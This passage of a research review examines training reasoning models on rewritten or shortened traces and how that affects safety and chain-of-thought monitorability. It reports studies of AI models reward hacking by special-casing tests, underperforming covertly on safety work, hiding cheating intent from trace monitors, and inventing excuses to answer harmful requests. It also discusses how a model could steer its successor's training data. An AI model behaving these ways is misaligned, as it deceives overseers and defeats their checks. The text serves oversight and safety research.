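Filtering the training text doesn't help if the model picks up the trait from the scores. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used GRPO to train small models on their own lists of invented words or numbers. The judge that scored the lists was a copy of the same base model with a preference for one animal. They detected a small shift towards the judge's animal in 17 of 46 settings, though in several of those the animals that the trained model named barely changed. They found no transfer with judges from another model family. With judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers, some of these dispositions did show up in the trained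 model's answers.

### Good answers with bad reasons behind them

The most relevant experiment for reasoning traces used text in which people could partly see the problem. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) concerns coding problems with an incorrect test case. A model can write a proper solution and fail that test, or cheat by adding a special case for it. The experiment had three steps:

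1. GPT-4o-mini wrote solutions under a system prompt that encouraged cheating, with ten attempts per problem.
2. A model acting as judge removed every solution that cheated, and a researcher checked many of the rest by hand, which turned up two or three more.
3. SFT trained the model on the 146 remaining responses, without the system prompt.

Every training example was an honest solution, yet the model cheated more than it had before training. The reasoning in those examples is a likely cause. About half of the traces included a mention of a test case, 32% a stated intention to pass the tests, and 20% an observation that a test was wrong. Azarbal, one of the researchers, says that training on perfectly labelled outcomes can still increase a model's tendency to cheat.

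Among other models trained on the same data, GPT-4o cheated more than before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often cheated before training, cheated less. In every case, though, the model cheated more than one given standard training. The researchers conclude from this transfer between models that the effect isn't purely subliminal. The many mentions of tests are stronger evidence for this than the transfer, since Tang and colleagues have now found some subliminal transfer between unrelated models.

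The post also reports that training on these honest solutions produced nearly as much cheating as normal training on solutions that all cheated. One reader called the comparison unfair because the normal training kept the system prompt and so could teach the model to cheat only when told to.

Like the rewriting methods described earlier, this procedure has a model write under an instruction, filters the results by their answers, and leaves the instruction out of training. An instruction to tidy up a trace is far less dangerous than one to cheat, but in both cases the filter doesn't check the reasoning. Azarbal agreed that a valuable follow-up would be to rewrite the reasoning so that it no longer mentions the tests and see whether the effect disappears.

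Azarbal also describes the reverse of this procedure, called recontextualization. The model generates outputs under a prompt that discourages cheating, then trains on those outputs under a more permissive prompt, so that it learns to behave well even when the prompt would let it cheat.

### When practice at mathematics weakens refusals

Reasoning traces can change how a model handles harmful requests even if they contain nothing but mathematics and code. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, compared nine reasoning models with the models they started from, using 313 harmful prompts. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the prompts, and the reasoning models to between 60% and 95%. (The threshold was a score of 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, so not every such answer was dangerous.)

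The reasoning models could still recognise harm. When Yong and Bach asked some of them to classify the prompts, they labelled 95% to 99% as unsafe. But in their traces, the models often generated reasons to help, and then helped. When asked how to steal credit card data from a shop, one model suggested that the user might be a security professional testing defences, and then answered. Nothing in the prompt supported that guess, and Yong and Bach found none of the usual phrases for such excuses in that model's training data.

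To test whether these sentences matter, they stopped 102 traces at one of them and had the model write a different sentence. The original sentences shifted the model's internal activations towards compliance and away from treating the request as harmful, while the replacements had almost no effect.

Most of the nine models learned from other models' traces, so this result isn't mainly about self-generated data. But two had only reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own responses, and they showed the same problem.

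A small amount of safety data prevented most of the harm. Yong and Bach added 50 examples of careful reasoning about harmful requests to the 1,000 science and mathematics examples used to train one 7-billion-parameter model, then retrained it. The retrained model refused more than 95% of harmful requests, with no loss of reasoning performance. About 37% of its safe responses still contained an excuse for helping, but the model no longer acted on it.

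### Rewriting the unsafe steps

Rewriting can also be a remedy. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, have a model repair its own unsafe reasoning and then train on the result, a method they call Chain-of-Guardrail. The model first answers a harmful prompt. A larger outside model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, finds where the reasoning went wrong and what kind of excuse it used. The original model then makes one of two repairs:

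- **Recomposition** replaces the model's analysis of the risk and its plan for answering, and merges the new steps into the trace. SFT covers the whole repaired trace.
- **Backtracking** leaves the original trace alone and adds a self-check that changes course. SFT covers only the self-check and the new answer.

Mao and colleagues used 15,000 harmful prompts and three Qwen3 models. The first two columns of results measure harmful responses, so lower is better:

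| Model | SORRY-Bench | WildJailbreak | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 45.5% | 38.8% | 57.3% | 77.5% |
| with backtracking | 17.1% | 8.0% | 54.3% | 77.5% |
| with recomposition | 13.4% | 9.2% | 56.8% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 55.5% | 34.0% | 63.1% | 77.9% |
| with backtracking | 11.8% | 6.4% | 62.1% | 77.9% |
| with recomposition | 12.5% | 2.8% | 60.4% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 46.6% | 35.2% | 65.7% | 81.7% |
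| with backtracking | 14.6% | 8.8% | 61.6% | 77.1% |
| with recomposition | 7.1% | 3.2% | 62.4% | 82.1% |

Both repairs greatly reduced harmful responses on these two tests. On a third, JailbreakBench, the 32B model's score hardly changed (20.4% before training, 23.2% with backtracking and 17.1% with recomposition). Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell slightly each time. SafeKey, an earlier method, cut the 8B model's harmful responses on SORRY-Bench to 3.2% but lowered its GPQA-Diamond score to 41.9%.

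Training a model on its own repaired traces may reduce its abilities less than training it on another model's text. Training Qwen3-32B on 1,000 safety examples written by DeepSeek-R1 lowered its AIME 2024 accuracy to 72.9%. That dataset also differs from the repaired traces in size and prompts, so authorship may not explain the difference.

The backtracking experiments also tested including the original unsafe reasoning in SFT. The paper's text and table appear to label the versions with and without it in opposite ways, but the main method's scores match the version labelled "full mask", which presumably ignores all of the original reasoning. If so, including the unsafe reasoning raised the 8B model's harmful responses from 17.1% to 23.6% on SORRY-Bench and from 26.8% to 59.8% on JailbreakBench, even though every trace ended safely. That would fit the perfect-labels result, in which training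 on bad reasoning did harm despite good answers.

### Could a model steer its own training data?

A model that rewrites its own traces chooses much of the text used to train its successor. It could in principle use this to preserve a preference, and a filter that checks only answers wouldn't stop it. The perfect-labels experiment shows that the writer's instructions can influence the trained model even when the answers in the training data are correct. Subliminal learning shows that this kind of influence can occur without being visible in the text. In both cases the effect came from a prompt or from earlier training, not from a plan by the model. To steer its successor deliberately, a model would also have to know that its edits will become training data and predict what training on them would do.

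In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, but the comparison used coding tasks, not trace rewriting. Yao and colleagues did test self-rewriting, but they measured accuracy, length and the style of the traces, which would not reveal a hidden preference.

A fairly simple experiment could directly test whether a model passes on a preference when it rewrites traces. Researchers could tell a model to love owls, have it rewrite correct mathematics traces, remove any mention of animals, and train a fresh copy on the rewrites. They would train a second copy on rewrites from the same model without the instruction. If the first copy then chose owls more often than the second, the rewriting would have carried the preference. To test deliberate steering, they could also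 tell the model doing the rewriting to pass on the preference.

Results from Tang and colleagues and from Kim and Choi suggest that using an editor from another model family should weaken any subliminal transfer. It wouldn't remove influence carried by the meaning of the text, and it can lower accuracy, as TokenSqueeze's trial with GPT-4o-mini showed. An editor that can only delete, as in *CLORE*, can't add new text, but it still chooses which steps to keep. Kim and Choi's results suggest that even choosing among a model's own outputs can pass on a preference.

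## Can people still check the reasoning after this training?

People can probably still check the reasoning if training shortens the traces only moderately, but heavy compression makes some influences on an answer harder to detect. This evidence comes from training with length penalties, and none of the studies below covers training a model to prefer rewritten traces. That training adds another risk, because it rewards the model for how its reasoning reads.

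### Good presentation and honest reporting

Arora and Zanette asked a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model for 1 + 1. Its trace was more than a page long and covered number lines, Boolean algebra and the Peano axioms. After training with a strong length penalty, the model wrote three sentences that identified the two numbers, added them and stated the sum. The new trace is far easier to read, but the model almost certainly knew the answer before it wrote anything, so neither trace shows how it arrived at 2.

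A judge that rates style can't tell the difference, so the higher judge scores after self-rewriting are not evidence of faithfulness or monitorability.

Rewriting can also make a trace a less accurate account of how the model reached its answer, because the model already has an answer when it writes the new version. Suppose a model works out a few small cases, guesses 45 from the pattern, and then finds an argument for 45. The rewrite might give only the argument. That would be better mathematics, but it would leave out how the model found the answer, and training would reward the model for writing it.

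OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives two reasons to expect ordinary reinforcement learning to produce informative reasoning traces. Training doesn't penalise the model for what it writes in the traces, and it favours whatever text helps the model reach a correct answer. Training the model to prefer rewritten traces weakens both reasons. The original and the rewrite both end in the correct answer, so this training rewards only the difference in presentation.

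Rewarding or penalising a model for the content of its traces can make its reasoning harder to check. Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised signs of cheating in a model's traces, and the model learned to hide its intent and kept cheating. MacDermott, Wei and colleagues penalised a model when a monitor made accurate predictions from its reasoning, and the monitor's performance fell. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) describes an indirect effect, in which rewarding a model for safe-looking outputs also teaches it to write safe-looking traces.

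An instruction to be orderly is much milder than any of these because it doesn't target signs of misbehaviour, but following it could still remove them. A sentence such as "The user seems to want option C" contributes nothing to a solution, so an editor looking for irrelevant text has good reason to delete it, and a verifier that checks the answer won't flag the deletion.

Rewriting traces could also make them easier to check. A monitor that overlooks a telling sentence among 10,000 tokens might notice it among 2,000, and a trace that doesn't mix several lines of thought is easier to follow. But when MacDermott and colleagues trained a model directly for monitorability, the results did not reliably improve.

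### The hint test

Researchers usually test faithfulness by adding a known influence to the prompt and checking whether the model acknowledges it in the trace. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". The faithfulness rate is the share of switches to the hinted answer in which the model acknowledges the hint in its trace.

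What counts as acknowledging it is surprisingly important. Take a question about which planet has the most moons, with a hint that favours Jupiter. The model answers Saturn without the hint and Jupiter with it. Here are three invented traces:

| Trace | Mentions the hint? | Gives the hint as a reason? |
|---|---|---|
| "Jupiter is the largest planet, so it should hold the most moons." | No | No |
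| "The professor says Jupiter, but I should work it out. Jupiter is the largest planet, so it should hold the most moons." | Yes | No |
| "I would have said Saturn, but a professor should know, so Jupiter." | Yes | Yes |

Suppose that before training, 20% of a model's traces don't mention the hint, 60% mention it without giving it as a reason, and 20% give it as a reason. After training, the shares are 40%, 25% and 35%. A test that counts any mention of the hint would correctly show a fall from 80% to 60%, while a test that counts only traces giving the hint as a reason would correctly show a rise from 20% to 35%.

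The test can also count a faithful trace as unfaithful. A model that samples its answers can switch to the hinted option by chance, and a trace that doesn't mention the hint would then be faithful. And because the rate doesn't penalize false alarms, a model that credited the professor in every trace, whether or not the hint had changed its answer, would score 100%.

### Three answers on length penalties

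A problem much like the one in that invented example seems to explain part of a real disagreement. Arora and Zanette reported that their length penalty made models less faithful, which they measured by searching for words such as "Stanford" and "professor". Two researchers who repeated the test in 2026 got similar figures with the same kind of measure, within the margin of error for all but one of the trained models. They then had a judge model decide whether each trace included a statement that the answer depended on the hint. By that standard, the same models became more faithful as the penalty increased.

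The replication also included two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B. They were trained with a similar penalty on about 2,400 mathematics problems, then tested on 5,000 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Faithfulness rose roughly in line with how much each model had shortened its mathematics traces.

Training may have increased faithfulness by making short traces more common, since the original model's short traces were already more faithful than its long ones. For Qwen3-4B under the strongest penalty, this accounted for about 41% of the rise. The rest came from greater faithfulness among traces of the same length, which the researchers couldn't explain. The trained models were also more likely to report using the hint when asked afterwards, even when given a trace written by the original model.

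Moving the hint from the start of the prompt to the middle or the end also changed the measured rates considerably, so two studies can disagree even if they define faithfulness the same way.

MacDermott and colleagues found that, after controlling for accuracy, length penalties had no consistent effect on how well a monitor could use a model's reasoning to predict a hidden variable that mattered to the model's behaviour. The control is important because a penalty can make a model worse at its task, and that alone may make its reasoning muddled and harder to interpret. Their penalty counted words, and models learned to exploit the reward by reasoning in Chinese, presumably because Chinese doesn't put spaces between words. Many people couldn't check that reasoning, although a monitor that reads Chinese could.

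### Why a model can become harder to predict

The broadest comparison comes from Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Think on 2,223 competition problems with three kinds of length pressure:

- ThinkPrune cuts off each response at a fixed limit, so a response that fits gets no further pressure to be short.
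- L1 puts a target length in the prompt and penalises any distance from it. The tests used targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens.
- The group penalty from Kimi k1.5 rewards correct responses for being shorter than others to the same problem.

They measured faithfulness by prediction instead of hints. A second model sees a question and the trained model's answer, then predicts the trained model's answer to a similar question. It does this with and without the trace. If a is the share of correct predictions, the score is

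$$\text{score} = \frac{a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}}{1 - a_{\text{without}}}$$

For instance, if the trace raises correct predictions from 70% to 79%, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30% of the possible improvement.

The score fell significantly in 11 of 15 combinations of model and setting. For Olmo3-7B under L1, it fell from 38.4% to about 21%, and traces became about 70% shorter. But shorter traces don't have to be less informative. The group penalty cut Qwen3-8B's traces by 65% and raised its score from 29.8% to 33.1%.

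Most of the loss came from models that had become less consistent. If a model gives different answers to the same question on different attempts, no trace can make it fully predictable. Changes in the score correlated more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46).

Predictions about diabetes from patient records show the problem. Before training, Olmo3-7B answered yes for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and no for 99% of the others, and its traces named glucose as the deciding factor. After training with L1 and a 1,000-token target, it answered yes in 91% of samples for diabetic levels, about half for prediabetic levels and a quarter for normal ones, but its traces still named glucose. The score for that task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%, although the model was not obviously concealing anything.

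Inconsistency doesn't explain all of the results. When a small change in the patient's record changed the model's answer, the traces were misleading even before training and lowered the predictor's accuracy by 2 to 3 points. After training, they lowered it by a further 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 combinations. These cases matter most to someone who wants to know what would make the model change its answer.

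### What a monitor can still detect

Monitorability held up better. Lewis-Lim and colleagues gave a monitor only the trace and asked it whether an added cue had changed the answer. Their score is roughly the share of influenced answers that the monitor catches times the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% would score 0.72. Unlike the hint test, this score penalizes false alarms, so a monitor that flags everything would score 0.

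In one set of tests, the cue was a user's opinion. No trained model's score fell by more than 0.08, even when traces were up to 70% shorter. The shortest traces still opened with a summary of the user's views and related the answer to them.

The other set added a misleading sentence to medical questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a particular wrong option. Scores fell by 0.1 or less for most trained models. Training with L1 at a 512-token target lowered scores by more than 0.2 on all three models, with Qwen3-4B falling from 0.87 to 0.62. The drop depended on how much training had shortened a model's traces relative to their original length, not on their final length. Olmo3-7B scored 0.49 after training with that L1 target, while Qwen3-8B scored 0.83 after training with ThinkPrune, even though Olmo3-7B's traces were longer.

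The two Qwen models failed in different ways. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the cue, and the monitor judged that it had ignored the cue in 40% of the responses that gave the suggested answer, up from 6%. Qwen3-4B tended to still mention the cue but say that it agreed with the model's own clinical argument. Such responses rose from 11% to 37%. A keyword search would count Qwen3-4B's traces as faithful, which is a good reason to prefer the stricter version of the hint test.

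Self-rewriting and ThoughtFold mostly cut less text than the most damaging setting here, which removed about 70% of the text on the opinion test for Qwen3-4B. This is mildly reassuring about length, but it doesn't address the effect of training on edited text. An editor could easily turn "the colleagues say C, so C" into a clinical argument for C.

### Shortcuts that readers may or may not see

The 2026 replication found a different side effect, which was that the model worked less carefully when its reasoning was shorter. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B a text of about 2,500 tokens containing one misspelling, "independant", and asked it to count the errors. The original model recited the text word by word and was right in 94% of attempts. After training with the penalty, it was right in 84%. In half of its wrong attempts, it considered whole paragraphs at a time and reported no errors.

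With about 100 attempts per model, the ten-point drop is roughly 2.3 standard errors, so it is probably real. The model returned to the word-by-word method when it was told to think step by step. A person reading the trace could also see that the model had taken a shortcut by checking paragraphs instead of words.

A judge reading the traces found no sign of another shortcut. In a programming test, the model had to move one method out of a class and return the complete code. On two tasks, a heavily compressed version of Qwen3-4B often made the requested change but left out the methods that followed. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later method also needed editing, the model performed as well as before. It had apparently dropped only text that needed no changes. That is less alarming than skipping the requested edits, but the user had asked for the complete code.

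### Ordinary reinforcement learning moves the baseline

OpenAI measured monitorability with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Some introduce an influence on the model, as the hint test does. In others, the monitor must identify which of a few possible solution methods the model used, or predict a property of the output, such as whether the model cheated. Monitors that read traces did substantially better than those that read only actions and outputs in almost every setting, and models that reasoned for longer tended to be easier to monitor.

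In two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose early and then changed little. OpenAI notes that these are only two examples and that much larger runs could behave differently.

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found that the early rise depends on the training data. They trained Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with GRPO and scored the monitorability of both from 0 to 1. Training on mathematics alone raised the average score by up to 0.11 in the first 300 steps, but it later fell 0.04 from that peak. Instruction-following data gave larger gains, and adding a stage of it after training on other subjects raised Qwen3-4B's peak score from 0.54 to 0.64. Monitorability did not reliably improve when task performance did.

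This complicates any test of self-rewriting, because self-rewriting runs inside GRPO. If monitorability went up, GRPO might have caused the rise, and the rewriting might even have made it smaller. Xiong and colleagues link the gains to narrower responses and more attention to the prompt, not to answers that depend more on the trace. A better score on the hint test may therefore mean only that the model refers to its prompt more often.

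### When rewards reach the trace by accident

*Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's evaluations, lists length penalties and accidental pressure on traces during training among the reasons monitorability might decline. Such accidental pressure has already occurred at Anthropic.

Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed reasoning traces to the reward function in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic found it in tasks involving computer interfaces, office work and a small set of science and engineering environments. An earlier, separate error had exposed traces in fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's traces had also been exposed to the reward function, apparently because Anthropic had not decided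 whether preventing this was a priority.

The safety group Redwood Research argues in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that this accidental training significantly reduces confidence in what the traces reveal. It also warns that if developers use these models' traces to start training later models to reason, the later models could partly inherit obscured thinking. The same concern applies to any method that trains a model on an earlier version's traces.

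It is uncertain how much harm the errors did. The reward for completing an office task might not depend on the trace. It wouldn't if a simple program checked the result, but a model acting as the judge could well mark down a trace that states an intention to cheat. One Redwood researcher guesses that Anthropic's models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, but that these incidents are not the main cause.

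According to Redwood Research, Anthropic did not rely much on monitoring reasoning traces to argue that its models posed little risk, so keeping the traces monitorable was not a top priority. Redwood therefore doesn't treat the incidents as typical of Anthropic's safety work.

It also suggests two checks. Developers can alter a trace, leave the rest of the response alone, and see whether the reward changes. They can also inspect a random sample of the reward function's inputs. If traces are exposed to the reward function in 8% of episodes, a sample of 100 episodes would miss all of them about once in 4,000 tries. If the rate is 0.01%, a sample of that size would have a 1% chance of including an exposed episode.

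### Practical precautions

Developers who rewrite traces deliberately shape their content, so they need a record of what the editing removed. They can store each original with the edited version, the editing instruction and the name of the editing model. Deletions are easy to log exactly, but finding what a full rewrite removed requires comparing the meaning of the two versions. Running the same monitor over both versions before training would show whether the edits had removed warning signs. The stored originals are less useful after training, because the trained model writes the shorter version directly, without first producing a longer draft that people could check.

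Sentences about the user's wishes, hints, tests, instructions or the model's own intentions should stay unchanged. A monitor can mark them before the trace is edited, so that the editor copies them as they are. But if these sentences contain bad reasoning, training on them can reinforce it, as the experiments with unsafe traces suggest. To avoid this, developers can mask the sentences in the loss, or leave the whole trace out of training and keep it for investigation.

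Researchers should also measure monitorability before and after training, and compare the results with those of a second model trained on the same problems without the edits. The test should report mentions of a hint separately from statements that the answer relied on it, vary the hint's position, and include answers that the hint didn't affect. It should also cover different kinds of influence, because traces that still revealed a user's opinion sometimes hid a misleading medical cue.

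Developers can also check a model's reasoning by asking follow-up questions. OpenAI asked models whether they had used a hint or done something "sketchy", and let the monitor read the new reasoning as well as the reply. This helped most when the original reasoning was brief. Reading the reply alone helped less, so developers should keep the follow-up reasoning too.

Small samples can easily hide a decline in faithfulness. If each model switches to the hinted answer 500 times, a fall from 40% to 35% is only 1.6 standard errors. With 2,000 switches each, the same fall would be 3.3 standard errors.
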